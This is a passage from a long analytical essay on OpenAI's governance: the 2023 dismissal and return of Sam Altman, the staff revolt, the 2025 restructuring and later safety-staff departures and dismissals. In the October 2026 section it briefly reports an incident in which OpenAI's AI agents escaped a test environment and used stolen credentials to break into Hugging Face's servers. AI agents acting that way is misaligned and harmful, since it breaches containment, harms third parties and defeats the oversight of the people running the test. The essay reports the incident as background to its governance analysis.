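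Other candidates included Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, whom Scott called "great", and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella suggested. Most of the candidates had long careers in business. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions came from AI safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

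By that evening Altman was proposing a specific board to the Microsoft executives: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but without a seat on it. Smith thought Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was clever "but so mercurial", and too risky. Altman wrote that he would "accept it" after his conversations with Summers, that "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent the number.

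Altman was proposing this board to Microsoft, but he described it as one he would accept, which suggests that he had not designed it. Most likely he was passing on terms from his talks with the directors, who wanted D'Angelo to stay and Altman off the board. In that case, the outgoing directors had more say over their successors than the messages alone indicate.

At the trial, the two sides argued about how much say Microsoft had in choosing the new directors. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved them, which meant a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". According to GeekWire, Nadella had testified earlier that day that Altman and other OpenAI insiders started the discussions, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically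 appointed the new one, Luciano-Adams reported.

Taylor is right about the law. Neither Altman nor Nadella had a vote, and only the old directors could elect Taylor and Summers to the board. The outcome also fits Nadella's description better than Toberoff's. By Lopatto's (2026) count, Microsoft put forward 14 people, none of whom joined the board that November, though Desmond-Hellmann joined later. Summers got a seat despite Smith's objection. Microsoft also opposed Greene and Gordon, who did not get seats, but there is no sign that the outgoing directors had wanted either of them, so its opposition may have made no difference.

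Still, Microsoft had more influence than "could have ignored" suggests. Before he closed the deal, Altman asked its executives whether they could accept the board. He had good reason to ask, because his threat to leave depended on their willingness to hire his colleagues, and OpenAI would need Microsoft's money and computing power if he returned. If Nadella had kept objecting to Summers, Altman might have held out for someone else, and the directors would then have risked the settlement by insisting on Summers.

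The power to choose the new directors was therefore divided. The outgoing directors could refuse to elect a candidate, Altman could refuse to come back, and Microsoft could put pressure on both. The employees, whose threat had forced the negotiation, had no vote on the result. They had suggested Taylor and Hurd in their letter, but only Taylor got a seat.

Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety and policy at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. The old board had been trying to add a safety expert. Neither Taylor nor Summers was one, and Toner, who worked on AI policy and security, had left the board.

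## Have the board or the staff restrained Altman since?

Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, but without a seat on the board. He got the seat back less than four months later, when the new directors finished the investigation promised in the settlement and declared their full confidence in him.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

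OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the blog post announcing the dismissal had accurately given the old board's reasons, and that dismissing Altman was within its "broad discretion". But they also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

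The finding that helped Altman most, that his conduct "did not mandate removal", is a weak defence because very little obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. Directors may have good reason to dismiss someone they could lawfully keep. The summary does not say whether Altman had misled the directors. It attributes his dismissal to a "breakdown in trust", which could describe a dishonest executive, an unreasonable board or both. The new directors, not the law firm, judged that Altman was the right leader.

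WilmerHale also found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". McCauley's later testimony is compatible with this because it was about Altman's honesty over safety reviews, but the summary gives no indication that such reviews had come up.

OpenAI released only a summary of the report, which names no witnesses and describes none of the incidents. In their November letter, the staff had complained that the directors would not give them written evidence, and the new directors did not give them any either.

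Altman rejoined the board with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. If a simple majority was still enough, four of the seven directors could now dismiss Altman, and he would need three allies to block them, more than before his dismissal. But he could again attend meetings and vote, and none of the three new directors had made a career in AI safety.

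The directors also tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both were sensible responses to specific complaints, such as the old board's late discovery that Altman owned the startup fund, but neither gave anyone new power to overrule him.

### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit company without caps on profits, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI's first plan for this change would have ended the charity's oversight of the business.

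The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and could challenge the plan. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. Her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, says in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in charge after "engagement and prompting" from both states. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

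The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and wrote that it would get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The stake was about a quarter of the stock, which implies the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion.

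The foundation owns only a quarter of the stock, but it controls the operating company through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, only the foundation's board can appoint the operating company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the agreement with the California Attorney General does not describe that power as exclusive, so other shareholders may also have some power to remove them. The operating company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or let other shareholders vote on directors. California must get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

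The states also changed OpenAI's plan so that the operating company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. The campaign Not For Private Gain explains that under OpenAI's first proposal, the directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

The foundation also kept a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. It can order OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This is a real check, and it may be easier to use than the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which failed in 2023, because the committee can stop a product without dismissing anyone. Staff would have less reason to threaten to resign over a delayed model than over the loss of a chief executive whose departure endangered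 their equity. Critics doubt that the committee's power is real. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September that the committee "supposedly" has a right of approval over the company's actions.

The overlap between the two boards helps explain their doubts. Every foundation director except Kolter was to sit on the operating company's board too, though Neowin reported at the time that all of them would. The states barred Kolter from that board, but he may observe its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. They also required the foundation to have a second director who is not on the company's board within a year. Even so, most foundation directors could be supervising a board on which they sat. California's remedy was annual training to remind them that their duty is to the mission.

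The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he had seen no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit board did try once, when it fired Altman in November 2023, but its decision lasted only five days. That reversal supports Weissman's conclusion better than the lack of evidence he cited.

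### Would a second dismissal be easier?

Neither state's terms mention dismissing the chief executive. A Delaware company's board can normally dismiss its officers, so the operating company's directors could presumably remove Altman. If they refused, the foundation could replace them with directors who would. Most of the operating company's directors must be independent of management. Judging by WilmerHale's criticisms, a board that tried again should investigate fully, let the chief executive reply, and warn the main partners beforehand.

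The directors had legal power in 2023, though, and the threat of a mass move to Microsoft still defeated them. Such a move would be harder to arrange now because OpenAI is much larger. It had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, nearly six times as many as in 2023. If staff still held about 29% of the company's value when the restructuring closed, as the $25 billion estimate implied for 2023, matching their equity would have cost about $145 billion. Few companies could afford that, and an employer might choose to hire only the most valuable researchers.

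On the other hand, the charity now has far more to lose. In 2023 it mostly had a claim on distant profits above the investors' caps. If a dismissal cut OpenAI's value by 20%, a $130 billion stake would lose $26 billion, more than the $25 billion that the charity first committed to health and AI resilience. Its directors could reasonably see that loss as damage to the mission, and anyone who wanted to keep Altman would certainly make that argument.

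The rule that directors may consider only the mission might not help much, because it covers only safety and security, and WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 dismissal was about neither. If the directors again lost trust in Altman but couldn't connect that to a safety decision, they could consider the effect on shareholders. A future board would probably find it easier to dismiss Altman properly, but it might still be unable to keep him out.

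### What the court decided

In April 2026, as part of his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and to give any damages to OpenAI's charity. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline for his claims. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) valued the suit at $150 billion.

Altman and OpenAI won the case, but the verdict was about a deadline. It did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, or whether the staff and Microsoft acted properly in getting him back. The sworn evidence against Altman remained on the public record.

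### The exit agreements

The staff's clearest success after 2023 concerned the provision that departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a release. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the exit papers also banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

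Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had executives' signatures on them, including Altman's. Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

People who had already left could not threaten to resign, but they had documents and a sympathetic press, and the story broke in the same week that Sutskever and Leike quit. The provision also threatened every current employee who held units, including those with no interest in safety, so management risked a dispute with nearly the whole company. OpenAI also gave up little by conceding, since it said it had never used the provision. The episode restrained the company's treatment of its staff and damaged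 Altman's credibility with some of them, but it did not reduce his authority.

### The safety researchers who left

Sutskever and Leike were the most prominent of a long series of departures. Fortune (2024) listed Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Aschenbrenner among those who had gone earlier that year. Saunders had resigned, while OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that by August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the preceding months.

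Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers could publish. He was guessing about his colleagues' motives, but the number of departures is hard to explain by ordinary turnover.

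The safety researchers' departures did not force management to change course. In November 2023 OpenAI risked losing the people who built and ran its models, but it could lose half its safety researchers and still release products, at least for a while. The researchers also left one or a few at a time, so the company never had to deal with all of them at once, and each departure left fewer people inside to object.

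In June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, published a joint appeal called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other methods had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests they did not feel safe using their names.

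OpenAI had already dropped most of its bans on criticism and opened its hotline, but the company ran the hotline, and it gave employees no right to approach a regulator. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, which protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped bring the issue to legislators' attention, but its signers could not make OpenAI accept the rest of their demands.

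The losses continued in early 2026, when OpenAI disbanded a team created to promote its mission and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". In February a researcher resigned because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

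### The 2025 court brief

Twelve former employees filed an amicus brief, a submission from people outside the lawsuit, in Musk's case in April 2025. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them in filing it. They wanted the charity to keep control of the business and argued that OpenAI was abandoning its founding nonprofit principles. Markov's declaration about Altman's integrity supported the brief.

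The twelve no longer worked at OpenAI and had no right to a decision from the court, but they could offer firsthand knowledge of what OpenAI had told its employees about the charity. Less than a month later, on 5 May, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all.

The change came from the attorneys general, who have power over charities, and it is the strongest restraint anyone has placed on OpenAI's management since Altman's return. They had the legal standing to challenge the restructuring and had been reviewing the plan for months before the former employees filed their brief. The brief probably played a smaller part, by adding to the pressure and giving officials useful evidence.

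### The petitions of 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Staff at OpenAI and Google responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They wanted their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let governments use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

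Lee (2026) counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI in the first days, about 1% of OpenAI's staff. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Signers could stay anonymous, which protected them but made it harder for undecided colleagues to see who had joined. Unlike the staff in November 2023, the signers did not threaten to leave.

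At the end of February, Altman announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. That sounds close to the limits the letter's signers wanted. But they had also asked OpenAI to stand with Anthropic, and OpenAI made its deal while the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing one. The letter did not stop Altman from signing, though it may have made it harder for him to sign without stating any limits.

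A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July. In it, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. According to the dismissed researchers discussed below, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, or at most about 9% of the company if it had grown since March. Jakub Pachocki, who resigned in solidarity with Altman in 2023 and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of them.

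This time management agreed with the staff. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. But the signers had asked the government to act, not OpenAI. Altman could endorse their request without giving up power or delaying a model, so we can learn little from this about whether staff could make him do something he opposed.

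### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. In that incident, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

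OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called the violations a breach of trust. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It did not publish details of any violation.

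The researchers gave a fuller account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including Kolter's committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say that they worked within the norms of the time. Each case was different:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules while the investigation went on.
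- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove it, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

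Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter is more cautious about OpenAI's motive. Its main argument is that employees can no longer tell what the company allows, so they will stop raising concerns or working closely with outside experts.

That argument holds whether or not the dismissals were justified. The researchers confirm some of the contacts and access at issue, and OpenAI may have had good reason to treat them as violations, since a company that builds dangerous technology has to protect confidential information. But if it dismisses safety staff without telling their colleagues which acts broke the rules, a cautious employee will avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with an evaluator.

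OpenAI also explained the dismissals much as the old directors had explained Altman's, saying it had lost trust and giving almost no details. In 2023 the staff rejected that explanation and forced Altman's return within days. This time, Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", and the three researchers ended their letter with the slogan of the 2023 revolt, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". By early December, no public revolt on a comparable scale had followed. The three researchers, however respected, could not offer their colleagues jobs elsewhere, and their dismissal did not threaten anyone else's equity.

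They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, to set clear rules for working with outsiders, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR.

OpenAI did not retreat on that last point. It announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works inside the company within an agreed scope and can publish its own conclusions, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Altman had made the promise before the dismissals, so the researchers' letter cannot have caused it, but the letter may have made the promise harder to abandon. The assessors can report their findings to the public and the foundation's directors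 but cannot halt a model or overrule Altman. They will learn less if OpenAI's researchers are afraid to talk to them.

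## Did the staff check a controller or strengthen one?

Few people dispute that in November 2023 four directors dismissed Altman, nearly the whole staff objected, and he came back. Writers disagree about how to interpret these events. Some think the staff removed the only restraint on Altman, while others think they stopped four people from using great power without explaining themselves. Others believe that money decided the outcome, or that the directors would have won if they had handled the dismissal competently.

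### Defeating the only body that could dismiss Altman

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, made the case against the staff by counting board votes. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November, Gwern called the board "the only oversight" on OpenAI's chief executive and argued that Altman had tried to take over the board. If Toner had left that autumn, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of the five remaining directors, a majority that could appoint a friendly replacement and then several more.

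Any such plan depended on Sutskever, who was looking for a chance to remove Altman. Under the 2016 bylaws, removing Toner also took four of six votes, so Altman needed at least one outside director. His claim that McCauley wanted Toner gone would therefore matter more than it first appears. Whatever he intended, the directors had reason to fear that their majority would not last. They removed Altman while they still had it, and the staff's revolt then forced three of the four off the board.

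Toner and McCauley wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's attempt to govern itself, but that it had not worked. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes their accusation that Altman's behaviour "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". If they are right, the board was already losing control of the company, and the staff took away much of the control it still had.

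Some academic work supports this view. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public statements, cites Altman's return as evidence that governance open to "pressure or capture" is unsound. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that the crisis scattered OpenAI's safety-minded technical leaders among new and probably competing organisations. It lists John Schulman, a co-founder, who left in August 2024; Murati, who left in September; and Lilian Weng, a vice president for research and safety, who left in November. The link to the crisis is weak, because these people left nine months to a year after it, and Murati's name had been first on the staff letter.

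The best reply is that the staff overturned one decision and left the board's power to dismiss Altman intact. After the settlement, any two of the three directors could dismiss him, and he no longer had a vote. Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist in 2024, writing that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". On their account, OpenAI still had a working board, which had formed a better opinion of him. They were not neutral, since they had already declared their confidence in him. A future board would also expect the staff to resist, so it would find the power to dismiss Altman harder to use.

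### Stopping four people who had not explained themselves

IAI's *We need to democratize AI* calls it alarming that a company, its people and the public were "at the mercy of just four board members' decisions". The directors were legally accountable to almost nobody. Usually only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. An attorney general's review can take months, while the staff, with Microsoft's help, reversed the decision to fire Altman within a week.

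Other critics of the board object to the arrangement itself. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand that Unilever used to own. In all three, investors supplied the money but did not have the final say over how management balanced profit against a social mission. Fried and Reiter are concerned about investors, but OpenAI's employees were in a similar position, and they often had a large part of their wealth in the company.

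City Journal, a conservative American magazine, accuses effective altruists of believing that only they could be trusted with AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The signers defended themselves on narrower grounds. In their letter, they objected that the directors had not explained their decision, which amounts to objecting to anyone using that much power without giving reasons.

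But the staff's demands do not fit this defence well. They asked for new directors but did not ask that directors be made to explain their decisions. *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article about the settlement, pointed out that without deeper reform the new board would keep "the same unchecked powers". Employees gained no vote, no right to see evidence and no procedure for removing a director. Four months later, the new board published only a summary of the WilmerHale review, and the staff did not revolt again. This does not prove the signers insincere, since people can stop a bad decision without having a better system ready. But it suggests that a board's failure to explain itself was not enough to make them revolt when Altman kept his job.

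### Carrying capital's threat

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies giving up their social aims under market pressure. Suppose a company earns less than it could because it refuses to pollute. A bidder who plans to pollute can offer shareholders a higher price for their shares. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but each owns so little of the company that refusing would not stop the sale, so they take the money. Directors who expect such a bid start to pollute first, so that the bidder has nothing to gain.

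OpenAI tried to prevent such pressure by capping investors' profits and giving them no vote on directors. *Amoral Drift* argues that it guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI had also given employees and Microsoft rights to future profits, which made them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders": people or companies that a business cannot work without and that stand to gain enormously from its growth. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but employees and Microsoft could stop OpenAI's work. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to Microsoft's servers.

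Hart and Zingales's point about small shareholders also applies to a letter with hundreds of names. Suppose an employee would give up $1 million to keep the charity in charge, but thinks one more signature has only a 1% chance of changing the outcome. To this employee, the expected harm from signing is $10,000. If refusing might mean exclusion from a future share sale worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, it makes sense to sign. Everyone could reason this way, and the charity would then lose control even if most employees wanted it to stay in charge.

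Drawing on their experience as board members, Toner and McCauley similarly concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Chowdhury judged in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI came out of the crisis looking "even more like a for-profit corporation than a nonprofit".

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons for AI companies and a "dire warning" from the turmoil. According to Board Agenda (2023), he believed that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug". He thought good corporate governance could help for a time, but that only governments could regulate such risks in the long run.

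The main problem with this explanation is that "capital" covers both Microsoft's money and the employees' own units, although Microsoft and the employees wanted different things. Most employees would rather have stayed at OpenAI, and Microsoft would rather not have paid $25 billion to hire them, but they agreed on bringing Altman back. The first resignations also came before Microsoft had offered anything, so the staff were not simply conveying Microsoft's threat.

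The chapter's evidence about employees' motives is thin too, and it admits it "can only speculate" about some of what happened. It says employees' equity rose by nearly 300% between two share sales, but the valuations it gives, $29 billion and $80 billion, imply a rise of about 176%. That is still a powerful motive, but some employees with equity refused to sign, and the four men who resigned on the first day put theirs at risk. Money therefore better explains why the directors gave way than why the revolt began.

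### Losing through the board's own errors

*OpenAI and open wounds*, from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, blames the process. It says the board eroded its own authority by giving no notice, communicating unclearly and barely consulting investors or executives. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, adds that the directors gave little thought to who would succeed Altman. *Amoral Drift* also allows that the directors may have "miscalculated, or misread" the power of employees and Microsoft, partly because they were so far from the daily work.

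On this view, a competent board might have won with the same evidence. It would have waited about three weeks for the share sale to close, prepared a successor willing to defend the decision, told Nadella beforehand and published a few documented incidents. The staff could still have shut the company down, but fewer would have wanted to. Boards could then learn from November 2023 how to dismiss a popular chief executive, but it would be poor evidence of how much power employees have over a board that handles the dismissal well.

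Fortune (2023) found governance experts divided over whether OpenAI's structure could ever have worked, even with better management. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University called the structure "sensible", but thought the pressure to make money from the technology might be "just too great".

The directors also had reasons for some of their mistakes. Warning Microsoft or the executives might have given Altman time to prevent the vote, and each week of delay risked losing the majority. Their evidence was thin partly because they relied on Altman for much of what they knew about the company. Fortune reported Toner's statement that Altman had made the board's job "very difficult" for years by withholding information.

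Murati and Sutskever signed even though they knew more about the evidence than the other signers. Boards sometimes handle dismissals clumsily without employees forcing them out. The board's errors help explain why the staff were angry, but the directors lost because the staff could stop the company from working.

### Which kind of control?

Much of the disagreement over whether the staff checked or strengthened a controller depends on which kind of control a writer has in mind.

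| If a controller is | The controller was | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever has the legal right to decide | The nonprofit board | Reversed its decision, and so checked it |
| Whoever can get decisions carried out | Altman | Brought him back and removed most of his overseers, and so strengthened him |

Both statements can be true. IAI and the signers were referring to the board, which used a legal power without explaining why, while Gwern was referring to Altman, who ran the company, and to how few people could stop him.

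Choosing a definition doesn't settle whether the staff were right. Suppose the board had dismissed a chief executive for faking safety results, and the staff had forced his return because the directors would not publish the proof. The staff would still have checked a formal controller, but hardly anyone would praise them for it. The directors were silent in both cases, so someone who approves of only the real revolt must believe that the accusations against Altman were weaker or less serious.

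For AI governance, effective control deserves more weight than formal power because it determines which models a company trains and releases. The directors could not build anything without the staff, but they could have used their formal power to let the company collapse. The staff prevented that, but they also made it harder for any later board to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

### Changing one condition at a time

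Another way to compare the four explanations is to ask what would probably have happened if one thing had been different.

| Change | Likely result | Explanation it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board publishes its evidence | A smaller or slower revolt | The board's own errors | Moderate |
| No share sale is pending | Somewhat fewer signatures | Capital decided | Weak |
| Microsoft offers no jobs | The directors hold out longer, and perhaps win | Capital decided | Moderate to good |
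| Staff distrust the chief executive | Probably no mass letter | Staff strengthened Altman | Indirect |

Published evidence would have answered the signers' main complaint. The directors could have released documents about the startup fund, for example, without naming Murati. Some employees would probably have waited to sign, which could have made others hesitate. Markov's later loss of trust in Altman supports this. But Leike and Aschenbrenner wanted the directors to resign even though neither signed. So there is fair evidence that disclosure would have weakened the revolt, but little that it would have prevented it. If disclosure had worked, that would also have supported the signers' claim that they objected to unexplained power.

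Without a pending share sale, employees would have had one less reason to hurry. But most of their wealth would still have been in units, which would have lost value if the company collapsed. If the directors had waited until December, employees who sold would have had some cash and perhaps felt safer, but many would have kept most of their holdings. A good test would compare signing rates among employees with large and small holdings, but OpenAI has not published those figures. The available evidence is mostly a few anonymous interviews.

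There is better evidence about Microsoft in Toner's testimony about its offer and in Murati's doubt that resignations alone would move the directors. Both concern why the directors gave way, so they support the claim that capital decided the outcome, but they don't show that capital caused the revolt.

The hardest case to imagine is an equally unexplained dismissal of someone the staff distrusted. Many employees would probably have been relieved, or at least willing to wait for an explanation. The closest comparison is from autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers with little explanation and no comparable revolt followed. That suggests the signers of 2023 were not defending a general rule against unexplained dismissals. But the comparison is poor because the researchers did not run the company, and most of the staff had joined since 2023.

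These conditions were also connected, so changing one would probably have changed others. Thrive expected Altman to return, and Microsoft built its offer around him. If the staff had distrusted him, investors might have welcomed his dismissal and Microsoft might have had no reason to hire anyone.

### Does staff power have a direction?

The comparisons suggest that staff power can help or hinder a chief executive, depending on what employees know, what they stand to lose and whom they trust. Google's staff used theirs against management in 2018. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That autumn, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day strike over sexual harassment. The strike helped end forced arbitration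 for full-time workers, which had kept their complaints out of court.

Google's employees had learned about a specific project they disliked, and they could oppose it without wiping out their savings. OpenAI's employees had little information in November 2023, much of their wealth depended on the outcome, and many trusted Altman more than directors they hardly knew. The contrast fits the idea but is a weak test of it, because a writer with three factors to choose from can explain almost any protest afterwards by stressing whichever one fits. A better test would be to measure all three before a dispute and predict which side the staff would take.

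The idea also leaves out the advantage a chief executive has over a board in winning employees' support. Chief executives speak to employees all the time, influence pay and share sales, and choose many of the people who work for them. OpenAI's part-time directors did none of this regularly. Employees may find it easier to oppose an executive over one project, as they did at Google, because they don't have to choose a new leader.

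*Amoral Drift* suggests that a company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it had accidents. At OpenAI, this might have made some employees more hesitant to defend an executive accused of misleading the safety board. But someone has to measure safety, and whoever does gains power over everyone's pay. Three years is also too short if the worst dangers appear much later, and few people would accept shares that took decades to vest.

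Even Google's protesters doubted that they could supervise management for long. After the Maven campaign, employees had to write another letter about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that opposing one bad project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Employees can also only oppose projects they find out about.

### What one case can support

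The OpenAI case is a counterexample to the claim that a board controls a chief executive simply because it can dismiss him. It also shows that the staff of a leading AI company can organise within hours, and that a large partner can greatly strengthen their threat to resign.

The OpenAI case cannot show how often this would happen. Each of the four conditions in the table could be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and OpenAI's crisis shows only one. Publishing the evidence might have made no difference while Microsoft was offering jobs but a large difference if it had not been, and a single case can't separate these effects. People also write far more about a revolt that brings back a famous chief executive than about a dismissal that staff quietly accept, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often staff win.

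CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) called the revolt "informal unionization without the actual union" and suggested that it might embolden employees elsewhere to defy boards. That was a reasonable guess two months after the revolt, but OpenAI's own staff have not revolted again. Unlike a union, which could have negotiated again the following year, the signers had only a letter that stopped mattering once the directors gave in.

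Sworn testimony and private messages are better evidence of the directors' decision than of the employees' motives. Only a handful of directors had to change their minds, and three of them have testified. More than 700 people signed the letter, each for a mix of reasons, and few have publicly explained why.

### Would the threat carry the same weight now?

To match the support of 2023, nearly 4,400 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees would have to sign. But a threat to quit can work without everyone. Suppose 300 people know how to train OpenAI's next model. They would have been 39% of the staff in 2023 but less than 7% now. A letter from them alone could look like a minority protest and still be just as dangerous for the company.

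If OpenAI lists its shares publicly as planned, employees will usually be able to sell vested shares after an initial waiting period, without management having to arrange a sale. That would make it easier for them to leave and give management one less way to punish critics. But the share price would react within minutes to news of a walkout, so everyone could see what the dispute was costing. US rules would require OpenAI to announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to publish the evidence behind a dismissal.

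Automation could matter more than either. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, but writing code is only part of the work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If every developer there had left, at most about 12% of the changes could have gone ahead as before, and those were probably the easier ones.

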